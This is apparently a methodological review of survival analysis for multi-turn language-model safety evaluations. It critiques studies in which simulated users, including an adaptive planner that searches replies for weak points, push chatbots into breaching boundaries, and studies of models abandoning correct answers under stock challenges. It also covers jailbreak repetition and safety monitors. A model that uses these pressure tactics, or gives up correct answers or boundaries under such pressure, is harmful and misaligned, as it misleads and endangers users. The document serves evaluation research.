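A user's departure can count as censoring or a competing event, depending on the question. In the life table, an estimated 37% of conversations would have failed by turn 8 if every user had stayed (censoring), while 35% (seven of 20) failed before the user left or the conversation reached its limit (competing event).

### Regression on the turns before the first failure

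To find out whether the hazard depends on the chatbot or the scenario, an analyst can create one row of data for each turn, up to and including the first failure or the last observed turn. The label is 1 if the first failure occurs at that turn and 0 otherwise. The 20 conversations produce 117 rows, seven of them labelled 1. Logistic regression on these rows fits the model

logit(h_c(t)) = α_t + βB_c

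`first_failure ~ factor(turn) + chatbot`

where B_c is again 1 for chatbot B and 0 for chatbot A, and each turn has its own baseline α_t. Singer and Willett (1993), in *It's About Time*, recommended such discrete-time methods to education researchers, and Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a model of this form to runs of up to 20 steps.

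Entering several turns of one conversation as separate rows looks like the very mistake that cluster-robust errors are meant to repair, but here it is legitimate. A conversation that first fails at turn 3 has probability

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3),

and logistic regression multiplies the same three factors. The product comes from conditioning each turn on the ones before it. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, stress that it does not assume independent labels within a conversation. A row for turn 3 exists only if the labels at turns 1 and 2 were both 0, so those labels can add nothing that the row does not already imply.

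The argument applies only to turns of the same conversation up to its first failure, so conversations that share a scenario still need to be clustered by scenario. As with GEE, the estimated hazard describes only the conversations still running at each turn.

A separate baseline for every turn does not work well in small evaluations. Six of the eight turns in the life table have no failures, so the model has the same separation problem as mixed-effects models when a chatbot never fails. Steele and Washbrook suggest grouping neighbouring periods or replacing the separate baselines with a smooth curve, such as a quadratic in t. In their data on the age at which people first moved in with a partner, using a quadratic hardly changed the estimated effects of the other predictors.

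The same rows can also be used to model competing events. Each row then has one of several labels (no event, failure, final refusal, user leaves), and multinomial logistic regression estimates a hazard for each type of event. The cumulative incidence of failure depends on all of these hazards, because a predictor that affects only refusals still changes how many conversations last long enough to fail.

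### Cox models and accelerated failure time models

Most medical studies use the Cox model instead, which multiplies the hazard itself:

h_c(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βB_c).

The factor e^β is the hazard ratio. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape, and software can estimate β without it. *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model* (Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson, 2026) compares the calculation to a lottery. At each failure, every conversation still at risk holds tickets in proportion to its e^(βB_c), and the software finds the β that best predicts which conversation fails. If ten conversations with each chatbot are at risk and the hazard ratio is 2, chatbot B's conversations hold 20 of the 30 tickets, so the next failure has a two-thirds chance of being B's.

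The model assumes continuous time, in which two failures never coincide, but four conversations in the life table fail at the same turn. Software has approximations for such ties, though Suresh and colleagues suggest treating time as discrete when there are many ties. Turns are already discrete, so the logistic model is usually the more natural choice.

The logistic model gives an odds ratio, which differs from a hazard ratio but is nearly equal to it when the hazard is low. Doubling the odds raises a baseline hazard of 1% to 1.98%, which is almost double, but raises a baseline hazard of 20% to only 33%. In Steele and Washbrook's data, women's odds of moving in with a first partner in a given year were 1.60 times those of men, while the hazard ratio was 1.48.

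An analyst can estimate hazard ratios from turn-level rows by replacing the logit with the complementary log-log function, log(−log(1 − h)), which gives the discrete version of the Cox model. In this model, chatbot B's survival curve is chatbot A's raised to the power of the hazard ratio. If 63% of A's conversations survive eight turns and the hazard ratio is 2, then about 40% of B's do (0.63² ≈ 0.40).

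Accelerated failure time models describe the time to failure rather than the hazard:

log T_c = μ + βB_c + σε_c.

Here e^β multiplies the time to failure, so a value of 1.5 raises a median of four turns to six. This is easy to explain, but the analyst has to choose a distribution for the random term ε_c, and the usual choices (Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic) imply that every conversation would eventually fail. In the life table, more than half of the conversations had not failed by turn 8, and none failed after turn 5. Any median from such a model would therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data.

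### Does an effect stay the same over the conversation?

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, so if chatbot B has twice the hazard of chatbot A at turn 1, it also has twice the hazard at turn 8. The logistic model makes the corresponding assumption about odds. Suppose 30% of chatbot A's conversations first fail at turn 2, 30% of chatbot B's first fail at turn 7, and the rest do not fail within eight turns. A single hazard ratio describes this difference badly, and survival after turn 8 is 0.70 for both. The restricted mean survival time over eight turns does distinguish them, at 6.2 for A and 7.7 for B, a difference of 1.5 turns. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose this measure for clinical trials in which hazards may not be proportional.

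When the data have one row per turn, the simplest way to check whether the difference between chatbots changes over the conversation is to add an interaction between chatbot and turn number and test whether it improves the fit. For the Cox model, analysts use Schoenfeld residuals. Each residual is the predictor's value for the conversation that failed minus its weighted average over all conversations at risk at that time, where the weights are the conversations' estimated hazards. If the residuals drift upwards or downwards over time, the predictor's effect is changing.

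Therneau and colleagues give an example with 137 lung cancer patients. A score of general fitness at the start strongly predicted who would die in the first three months but almost nothing after that. They suggest that the score may have gone out of date, or that most of the least fit patients may have already died. Patients with a score of 40 or less were 28% of the sample at the start but only 4% of those left after 200 days. A scenario's difficulty could seem to matter less later in a conversation for the same two reasons.

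These checks have little power when there are few failures. With seven failures, a test could detect only an enormous change, so a non-significant result would not be a reason to believe that the hazards are proportional.

### Predictors that change from turn to turn

Turn-level rows can include predictors that change during the conversation. In this conversation, the first failure comes at turn 4:

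| Turn | Is the user's message hostile? | Hostile messages so far | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 2 | 1 |

Each row may contain only information known before the chatbot replied. The row for turn 4 can include the user's message at that turn but not the length of the reply, because the reply and the failure occur together. None of these rows may contain anything from turns 5 to 8.

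Breaking this rule can produce a large apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 20% of user messages are hostile at random, that hostility has no effect, and that every reply has a 10% chance of being a failure. Conversations end at the first failure or after eight turns. If the analyst groups whole conversations by whether they ever contained a hostile message, 46% of conversations with a hostile message end in failure, compared with 79% of those without. Hostility seems to prevent failures because a conversation that fails early has fewer turns in which a hostile message could appear. In the turn-level rows, the hazard is 10% after both hostile and friendly messages.

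Medical researchers keep rediscovering this error. Therneau and colleagues took real survival data from lung cancer patients and, at each monthly visit, labelled a random 5% of the patients as having "responded". The hazard differed 1.9-fold between patients who ever "responded" and the rest (p < 0.001).

They also describe a study of breast cancer patients in which a higher total dose of chemotherapy seemed to prolong life, because patients who died early had not finished their treatment. Dividing each patient's dose by the amount they should have received by then reversed the bias. Doctors reduced doses more often in later cycles, so long survivors had lower percentages, and a smaller dose seemed to prolong life. Averages over a whole conversation can mislead in the same way. If users become more hostile over time, conversations that last longer without a failure will have a higher average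 hostility.

The solution is to use a running value, like the third column of the table above. *Analytical challenges in estimating the effect of exposures* (Evans, Pike and colleagues, 2021) examined whether moves between hospital wards affected the survival of 1,676 patients with bloodstream infections. A patient who died on day 3 could have moved at most three times, so the total number of moves partly reflected how long the patient survived. The study therefore used the number of moves up to each day.

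The error is easy to make with accelerated failure time models because they usually take one set of predictors per conversation. For example, *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) fits such models using summaries of how far the user's messages drifted in meaning over each conversation.

An estimated effect is not necessarily causal just because the analysis uses no future information. For example, users may become hostile because the chatbot has been evasive, and controlling for their hostility would then hide part of the harm caused by the evasiveness.

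### Failures after the first

An analysis of first failures ignores all later turns. It treats a conversation with one unsafe reply at turn 2 the same as one in which every reply from turn 2 onwards is unsafe. If the conversation continues after a failure, the analyst can add rows for the later turns, treat each failure as a new event, and include the number of earlier failures as a predictor.

When repeated failures are included, the analysis must account for clustering by conversation, because a conversation that fails once may be prone to failure. Therneau and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a drug against infections in 128 patients with an inherited immune disorder. The patients had 76 serious infections, including 32 second or later infections that a first-event analysis would have left out. The standard error of the drug's effect was 0.26 when the analysis treated infections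 in the same patient as independent and 0.31 with clustering by patient. The other common solution is a random effect shared by all of a conversation's failures.

Five unsafe replies in a row may be one failure that lasted five turns. In that case, it makes more sense to model two hazards, one for moving from safe to unsafe replies and one for moving back. Steele and Washbrook do this for people who move in and out of employment. For a chatbot, the second hazard measures how quickly it returns to safe replies.

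### How judge errors accumulate

A judge who is accurate on single turns can be very inaccurate about whole conversations. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 98%, meaning that it correctly passes 98% of safe replies. If its errors are independent, the share of faultless conversations of 20 turns with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Cancer screening has the same problem. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* estimates that a test with 98% specificity, repeated every year from age 50 to 74, would give 26% of people at least one false positive.

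A judge's errors are probably not independent, since a topic that leads to one error may lead to another. Suppose a judge makes no errors in 90% of conversations and wrongly flags 20% of replies in the rest. Its specificity is still 98%, but only about 10% of faultless conversations contain a false alarm. Estimating how often a judge will wrongly fail a conversation therefore requires validating it on whole conversations rather than on single replies drawn from many conversations.

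False alarms also make chatbots' failure rates look more alike. Suppose chatbot A truly fails at 1% of first turns and chatbot B at 2%, and the judge catches 80% of failures and has a specificity of 98%. It will flag 2.8% of A's first turns and 3.6% of B's, so a true ratio of 2 shrinks to 1.3. About 71% of the flags on A would be false. If the evaluation stops at the first flag, a false alarm also hides any real failure that might have followed. *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios* describes the same problem in flu vaccine studies, where follow-up ends at the first recorded infection whether or not it was really flu.

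If the judge's accuracy changes with the length of the transcript, the estimated hazard can show a trend even when the true hazard is constant. For example, if the judge's specificity falls from 99% at turn 1 to 95% at turn 20, the hazard of a chatbot that never fails will appear to rise from 1% to 5%. Statistical corrections often assume constant accuracy, which *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* acknowledges may be unrealistic. An evaluator should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately on early and late turns.

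Asking the judge twice and counting a failure only if both verdicts are failures reduces false alarms, but less so when the judge repeats its errors. With independent errors, the share of faultless 20-turn conversations with a false alarm would fall from 33% to 0.8%. If the judge repeats half of its false alarms on the second reading, the share would fall only to 18%. The rule also misses more real failures.

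Human review of the flags is more reliable. A reviewer reads the first flagged reply in each conversation and, if the flag is wrong, goes on to the next flagged reply. In 100 faultless conversations of 20 turns, the reviewer reads about 40 replies instead of 2,000. This works only if the conversations continue after a flag, and it does not find failures that the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, the reviewer also needs to read a random sample of the replies it passed.

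## What have survival studies of language models found, and do the conclusions hold?

Three recent studies measured when language models first fail in a conversation or task. Some of their findings hold up well. For example, simulated patients who adapted to a chatbot's replies got it to overstep its role sooner than patients who followed a fixed plan. Other conclusions do not hold, including the claim that gradual drift in what the user writes protects a model against failure.

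### What the studies timed

Li and colleagues measured how long models stick to a correct answer. They asked nine models 700 multiple-choice questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and sent up to eight follow-up messages challenging that answer. A conversation counted as failed at its first wrong answer. The data contain 36,951 turns. The questions and messages come from an earlier benchmark, *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The messages include "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expert authority, and a false agreement that names a wrong option as the answer.

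In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots as sources of emotional support. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles and played the patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Each conversation ended when the chatbot first breached a boundary, such as by promising that everything would be fine or agreeing to act as a therapist. In the static version, the patient followed a prepared plan whatever the chatbot replied. In the adaptive version, a planner looked for weak points in each reply and told the patient how to exploit them.

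Bogdanov and colleagues adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. The study covered 84,540 runs with eight language models under 64 conditions, which varied the agent's persona, whether it had to question itself before deciding, and whether it saw what other agents chose.

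In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply survival analysis to the related question of how many outputs a model generates before one is unsafe. They count outputs rather than conversation turns.

### Averages that leave out the runs without a failure

Cheng and colleagues report that the average breach came at turn 9.21 in the static version and turn 4.64 in the adaptive one. Both averages cover only conversations with a breach, which leaves out 19 of the 150 static conversations and 18 of the 150 adaptive ones. The restricted mean includes them by counting each as 20 turns:

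| Chatbot | Static: breached | Static: mean turn of breach | Static: restricted mean | Adaptive: breached | Adaptive: mean turn of breach | Adaptive: restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 9.4 | 88% | 3.64 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 11.2 | 88% | 6.25 | 7.9 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 11.2 | 88% | 4.02 | 5.9 |
| All three | 87% | 9.21 | 10.6 | 88% | 4.64 | 6.5 |

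The main finding holds, since breaches still came about four turns sooner with adaptive patients. But the comparison between chatbots changes. Among static conversations with a breach, Grok's breaches came earliest, but Grok also had the most conversations without one. Its restricted mean is about the same as Gemini's and well above DeepSeek's. The published averages also suggest that DeepSeek is the most sensitive to adaptive pressure, with breaches coming 5.5 turns sooner, compared with 4.7 for Grok. The restricted means differ by 3.8 turns for DeepSeek and 5.2 for Grok.

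Cheng and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for the published differences, and all of them exclude zero. For DeepSeek, the interval runs from 4.20 to 6.76 turns. But the two averages behind that difference are taken over different sets of patients, because 49 profiles produced a breach in the static version and only 44 in the adaptive one. Subtracting the restricted times within each profile would use all 50 profiles and take advantage of the pairing.

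In the marshmallow study, Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of agents claimed the reward early and that the median time to claiming, among those agents, was about 17 steps. The other published figures rule this out. The restricted mean over all runs was 16.47 steps, and 82.45% of runs lasted to the end. The steps are numbered from 0 to 19, so a full run counts as 19. That leaves an average for the runs that ended early of

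(16.47 − 0.8245 × 19)/0.1755 ≈ 4.6 steps.

If half of these agents had waited 17 steps or longer, their average wait would be at least 8.5 steps. Most claims came early. At the first step, 6.2% of all agents claimed the reward, accounting for more than a third of all claims. At each later step, only about 0.7% of the remaining agents claimed it on average.

The 17 cannot be the median of all runs either. More than 80% of agents were still waiting at the end, so the survival curve never falls to one half and has no median. The appendix lists the figure as 16.9785, and a separate table reports medians averaged over experimental cells (combinations of a model and a condition). The 17 therefore does not describe a typical claim or a typical run and is probably an average of 512 cell medians, with a value of 19 for every cell in which most agents waited. If agents typically claimed at once in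 one cell out of ten and waited to the end in the rest, the average would be 17.1.

The 17.6% may also be an average over cells, because the 14,025 recorded claims are only 16.6% of the 84,540 runs.

*Firm or Fickle?* has a more basic problem with the same kind of average. It measures the first turn at which a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For a conversation with no change, the paper's formula gives a value one higher than the number of turns, but its text gives −1. Suppose a model changes its answer at turn 3 in half of its eight-turn conversations and never does in the others. Its average is 6 under the formula and 1 under the text. With −1, a model that never changes its answer would get the lowest possible score, even though low scores are supposed to mean early changes.

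### How much of the timing comes from the script?

The patient profiles of Cheng and colleagues divide a conversation into three phases. In turns 1 to 6, the patient builds rapport by talking about everyday matters and may not make direct high-risk requests. In turns 7 to 12, the patient tests boundaries, for instance by suggesting that the chatbot is responsible for how they cope. In turns 13 to 20, the patient applies open pressure, such as a deadline or a forced choice between two bad options.

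The average static breach came at turn 9.21, in the middle of the second phase. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the gradual erosion of a boundary, but a chatbot whose boundaries never weaken could produce the same average. If it never breaches in the first six turns, because nobody asks it to, and then has a 30% chance of a breach at each later turn, its breaches will also come at turn 9.2 on average. Starting the second phase at turn 4 would lower that average to about 6 without any change in the chatbot.

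In pilot tests, Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that breaches are more likely after a gradual build-up than when a conversation opens with an extreme request, which chatbots tended to refuse. They give no numbers. An evaluator could measure the effect by sending the same request with and without the preceding conversation.

The script also complicates the comparison between the static and adaptive versions. The average adaptive breach came at turn 4.64, in the phase when the profiles forbid direct high-risk requests. The adaptive patients had no fixed script and aimed to reach a breach quickly, so they probably applied pressure earlier as well as more cleverly. An evaluator could separate the effects of timing and adaptation by sending the messages from an adaptive conversation with one chatbot to a second chatbot. The second chatbot would face the same early pressure without the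 adaptation, although some messages would not fit its replies.

The labels may also differ between the versions. GPT-5.2 was both the patient and the judge, and in the adaptive version a single agent judged the last reply and planned the next attack. If looking for weak points makes this agent more likely to label a doubtful reply as a breach, adaptive conversations will end sooner for that reason alone. Cheng and colleagues reviewed conversations from 20 randomly chosen profiles to confirm that the recorded breaches met the criteria, but they don't report an agreement rate.

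Reassurances, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine, made up about half of all breaches (56.5% in the static version and 48.5% in the adaptive one). Replies that condoned or encouraged self-harm were much rarer, but they are hard to count because each conversation ended at its first breach. If a chatbot offered a careless reassurance at turn 4, the study could not observe a worse reply at turn 12. Milder breaches are therefore competing events in an analysis of the most dangerous replies. Letting the conversations continue to turn 20 would show how often a mild breach is followed by a serious one.

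These problems affect the timing more than the overall result. In 263 of 300 conversations, a persistent simulated patient got a chatbot to overstep at least one boundary within 20 turns, and a test of single replies would have missed most of these breaches. The results don't show how long a real patient would take, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of risk in the real population.

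In the marshmallow study, the personas determined much of the outcome. At a given step, agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of claiming the reward that agents playing an adult had, and agents playing a senior had 5.60 times the adult odds. Agents whose persona craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those with a neutral attitude. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, almost every agent waited to the end.

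The rules also allowed agents to claim the reward at any time. An agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows is arguably playing its role well when it eats one, so calling that choice "inconsistency" is questionable. The share of early claims depends heavily on which personas the experiment included, and a different mix could have produced almost any share from zero to a large majority.

### Is cumulative drift protective?

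Li and colleagues studied how changes in the user's messages affect the risk of a wrong answer. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and defined the drift between two messages as one minus the cosine similarity of their lists. Abrupt drift is the drift between the latest message and the one before it. Cumulative drift is the sum of the abrupt drifts so far.

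In Li and colleagues' Cox model, abrupt drift raised the hazard of failure, with hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift lowered the hazard, with ratios between 0.2 and 0.8. They call abrupt drift "catastrophic" and cumulative drift "highly protective", and suggest that a model may adapt to a conversation once it has survived several shifts.

Their accelerated failure time models are the weakest support for this because they use one summary of drift per conversation. Total drift partly reflects how long the conversation lasted, just as the total number of ward moves in the hospital study partly reflects the length of the stay. If Li and colleagues summed drift only up to the first failure, their estimate that cumulative drift lengthens the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 has this flaw.

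The Cox model avoids it by comparing conversations at the same turn, when all of them have had equally many messages. But the two drift measures overlap, which makes their separate hazard ratios misleading. Write D(t) for abrupt drift at turn t and C(t) for cumulative drift. Since C(t) = C(t − 1) + D(t), their joint contribution to the log hazard is

β₁D(t) + β₂C(t) = (β₁ + β₂)D(t) + β₂C(t − 1).

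A sharp change in the latest message therefore acts through both coefficients, and its hazard ratio is the product of the two published ones, if both measures are in the same units. For Gemini, the product is at most 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so on these two measures a sudden shift would not raise the risk at all. For GPT-4o, it lies somewhere between 0.9 and 3.7. (A third measure, the distance from the average of all earlier messages, also changes when the user shifts abruptly, and had ratios of about 1.1 to 3.1.)

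In this equation, the protective coefficient β₂ means that among conversations that have survived to the same turn and just had an equally large shift, those with larger earlier shifts are less likely to fail now. Adaptation could explain this, but the benchmark's design suggests a simpler reason.

The user's messages come from a fixed set of eight. *Firm or Fickle?* has one experiment that repeats a single message and another that sends all eight in random order, and *Time-to-Inconsistency* appears to use the second kind. If so, the drift between two follow-ups depends almost entirely on which two messages are adjacent, and there are only 28 possible pairs. A message that proposes a specific wrong answer probably differs more in meaning from "Are you sure?" than an appeal to popular opinion does, and it may also be harder to resist. Li and colleagues did not include the type of message as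 a predictor, so an apparent effect of drift may really be an effect of message type.

This could make cumulative drift look protective, because each message occurs only once. Suppose two of the eight messages are hard to resist, with a 30% risk of failure each, and the other six carry a 5% risk. After four messages, a conversation that has survived both hard ones has only easy ones left, so its risk at the next turn is 5%. A conversation that has had neither has two hard and two easy messages left, so its risk is 17.5%. If the hard messages also produce more drift, high cumulative drift will coincide with low risk even though the model has not adapted.

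When a model keeps its answer after a hard message, that also suggests it is firm on that question. Conversations with high drift that are still going may therefore contain more questions on which the model would never have changed its answer.

Another result in the paper seems to contradict the claim of protection by linking high drift to earlier failure. Li and colleagues write that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. However, the accompanying table lists different medians for each statistical model, so the groups may be based on predicted risk instead of drift. If so, the text mislabels them and the comparison isn't direct evidence about drift.

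The data from Li and colleagues' experiment could be used to answer a more useful question than the one they asked: how much more likely is a model to fail after a proposed wrong answer than after, say, an insult? The messages come in random order, so chance decides which of the remaining messages a surviving conversation receives next. A survival model that used the type of message instead of drift, and adjusted for which messages remain, would give a fair estimate of this difference. The published analysis establishes only that models often abandoned a correct first answer after one of eight stock challenges, and that failures were more common after some sequences of messages than others.

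### Forecasts that look too good

Li and colleagues also compared statistical models by how well they predicted failures in a held-out fifth of the conversations. One measure was the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of conversations for which the statistical model correctly predicts which will fail first. The models' scores ranged only from 0.845 to 0.874, and the best Cox model scored near the top, at 0.868.

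The other measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and what happened (1 for survival, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. Here the accelerated failure time models seemed far superior:

| Brier score after | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 | Average over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.344 |
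| Log-normal accelerated failure time model | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.116 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

A score of 0.000 requires predictions that are typically within about two percentage points of the outcome, which means giving every conversation a probability near 0 or 1. That is implausible for a model that gets the order wrong in about 13% of pairs. The score more likely results from how the last turn is scored. Observation ends at turn 8, so no conversation can be observed surviving past it. If the score counts only conversations with a known outcome, all of them have failed, and a prediction of certain failure is always right.

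The Cox scores are also suspicious, because from turn 3 on they are worse than a coin toss would get. They rise quickly and then level off, much as the share of failed conversations would. Predicting that no conversation will ever fail would give a score exactly equal to that share, so the software may have produced survival probabilities near 100% for every conversation. Turns 6 to 8 account for about three quarters of the gap between the two statistical models, so the gap is weak evidence about which model describes the conversations better.

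Li and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that the effect of abrupt drift changed over the conversation (p = 0.032), which violates the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards. But the best average score, 0.175, belongs to a Weibull accelerated failure time model, which makes the same assumption. Its hazard is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹,

where predictors affect only λ. Changing λ multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. Nor does the violation show, as Li and colleagues conclude, that the risk of failure accelerates. The baseline hazard of a Cox model can already rise or fall freely, and the test concerns only whether the effect of a predictor changes.

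They propose using such predictions to monitor live conversations and hand risky ones to a person. In their test, the monitor raised an alert in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed and 19% of the 52 that did not. These 140 conversations seem to be only part of the test data. With at most nine answers per conversation, the 36,951 turns must come from more than 4,100 conversations, so a one-fifth test split would contain more than 800.

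The monitor would also be much less useful where failures are rare. In the test, 63% of conversations failed, so most alerts were correct. If 5% of conversations failed and the alert rates stayed the same, only about one alert in six would be correct.

### Are the models facing the same test?

Li and colleagues kept only conversations with a correct first answer, so a weaker model may look steadier because its remaining questions are mostly easy, as in the medical tests by Lopez and colleagues. But more of a weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which make it look less steady. Suppose one model guesses on 10% of questions and another on 40%, choosing at random from four options, and both answer the rest correctly. Each then abandons all of its correct guesses and 20% of its other correct answers. Guesses make up 3% of the first model's correct answers and 14% of the second's,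 so their failure rates are 22% and 31%, although they abandon answers they didn't guess at the same rate. Restricting the comparison to questions that all nine models answered correctly at first would reduce both problems.

The nine models were tested on the same 700 questions, so Li and colleagues should have clustered their standard errors by question instead of by conversation. They also split the data randomly into training and test sets by conversation, so nearly every question in the test set appears in the training set with another model. This overlap probably inflates the measured accuracy only slightly, because the predictors include a question's subject and difficulty but not its identity.

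### Agents that watch each other

In half of the marshmallow study's conditions, agents could see their peers' choices. Bogdanov and colleagues found almost no difference in risk between isolated agents and those with peers (odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.51). Their regression has a separate baseline for each step, but they don't describe any clustering by group or a group effect.

Equal rates in isolation and in groups do not show that agents ignored each other. Suppose that isolated agents claim the reward 17% of the time, and that in groups of ten, everyone copies the first agent to decide. Then 17% of groups will claim together and the rest will wait together. The overall rate is still 17% and the odds ratio is 1, although nine of every ten agents copied a peer. Each group would count as only one independent observation.

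Two other results weakly suggest that peers had some influence. Among agents that claimed the reward in view of others, 5% gave their peers' behaviour as a reason. Bogdanov and colleagues also write that agents that saw many peers claim were more likely to claim themselves. They use this to explain why the average number of claims seen by the remaining agents can fall over time. But agents in the same condition may claim together simply because they share a persona. An analyst could test for influence by assembling artificial groups from isolated agents with the same model and persona. If the number of claims varies more between real groups than between artificial ones, peers affected each other.

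Dependence matters most for the small effects. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of claiming by 10% (p < 0.001). If all runs were independent, the standard error of this effect with about 14,000 claims would be roughly 0.017 on the log-odds scale, so the estimate of 0.093 would be about 5.5 standard errors from zero. A design effect of eight would be enough to make it non-significant. The effect may also differ between the eight language models, which are a small sample for a conclusion about language models in general.

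The agents' stated reasons also changed over time. Craving or impulse accounted for 42.6% of the reasons in steps 0 to 5 and 16.0% in steps 14 to 19, while fatigue rose to 19.7%. This shift may reflect a change in which language models were claiming, rather than a change in any agent's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied a third of all classified reasons, tended to claim in the first few steps, and gave impulse as its most common reason. As its agents dropped out, other language models made up more of the later claims. Comparing early and late reasons within each language model would remove this effect.

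The differences between language models are too large for any of these problems to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 4,545 classified claims and GPT-4o mini produced 15. If each model had about an eighth of the runs, their rates were roughly 43% and 0.1%.

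## Does a conversation become riskier as it goes on?

Studies of multi-turn safety often report that risk grows with the length of a conversation. This can mean that longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure. It can also mean that the hazard, the chance of a failure at a given turn if none has occurred before, rises as the conversation continues, so that it is higher at turn 8, for example, than at turn 2. The strongest claim is that earlier turns cause later ones to be more dangerous.

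Longer conversations are by construction more likely to contain a failure, because adding turns cannot undo an earlier failure. This is true even if the hazard is flat and no turn affects another.

### More turns give more chances

A seven-turn conversation gives a model seven chances to fail, so a fair comparison is with seven fresh one-turn attempts at the same scenario. Another fair option is to compare hazards, which cover one turn at a time. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a multi-turn attack counts as successful when any turn succeeds, it should be compared with a one-message attack that gets as many attempts. Repetition alone can add a lot of risk. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports much higher failure rates for unchanged prompts sent 100 times than for the same prompts sent once.

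The formula for T independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, overstates the risk when scenarios differ, as in the example of 50 attack attempts. If half the scenarios have a 1% risk of failure per attempt and the other half have a 30% risk, the average is 15.5%, and the formula predicts at least one failure within seven attempts in 69% of scenarios. The true figure is 49%, because many failures occur in scenarios that have already failed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that cumulative rates depend on how the attempts are related. Running the fresh attempts is safer than calculating their results.

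### Companion chatbots over one to seven turns

Liao and colleagues ran separate conversations of each length from the same 1,300 settings and conclude that safety risks increase as conversations get longer. The table compares the average share of unsafe conversations with the highest share that the same number of fresh one-turn attempts could produce. That upper limit is the average of the formula's results for each of the ten models.

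| Turns | Unsafe conversations | Upper limit for as many fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 35.7% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 43.7% |

The chance of at least one failure in seven fresh attempts would be 43.7% only if all settings were equally risky for a given model. If the same settings failed every time, it would stay at 9.8%. The observed rate for seven-turn conversations, 28.1%, lies between these limits, so we cannot tell from the published figures whether a seven-turn conversation is more dangerous than seven fresh attempts. Only MiniMax-M3 exceeded its own upper limit at seven turns, with 18.5% against 17.0%. That gap is well within sampling error, because the model's one-turn rate is based on about 34 failures.

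The hazard can be estimated in two ways. One compares the conversations of different lengths. The other uses only the seven-turn conversations and the turn of the first unsafe reply in each:

| Turns | Hazard per turn, comparing lengths | Hazard per turn, within seven-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Both estimates fell after turn 3. Longer conversations contained more failures, but a conversation that had stayed safe for five turns was less likely to fail at the next turn than one that had stayed safe for two.

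The two estimates should agree at turn 1, since the first reply cannot depend on how long the conversation will last, and the simulated user's published prompt does not state the length either. The judge is the likely cause of the mismatch. It read the whole conversation, based the label on the most severe reply, and had to quote at least one offending reply but not all of them. If it skipped a mild early violation and quoted a worse one later, the first failure was recorded at too late a turn.

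The share of unsafe seven-turn conversations that were already unsafe at turn 1 is therefore probably higher than 16.4%. If 9.8% of all first replies in the seven-turn conversations were unsafe, as in the one-turn conversations, the share would be about 35%, and a one-turn test would still miss most of the unsafe conversations.

### Fifteen turns of mental health support

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested whether nine models keep to Chinese professional ethics when they give mental health support. A simulated user opened with one of 1,058 requests and kept pressing for up to 15 turns, and the conversation ended at the first violation. The share of initially clean conversations that later went wrong looks alarming next to the first-turn rate, but it covers 14 turns:

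| Model | Violation at turn 1 | Violation at turns 2–15, if turn 1 was clean | Equivalent constant hazard, turns 2–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 25.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 44.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1% | 72.6% | 8.8% |
| ChatCounselor | 66.7% | 82.4% | 11.7% |

For all nine models, the first turn was three to six times as risky as the average later turn. The hazard also fell over the later turns. If it had been constant from turn 2 onwards, GPT-5.5's violations after the first turn would have come at turn 8.2 on average, but they came at turn 5.4 on average. The other eight models show the same pattern.

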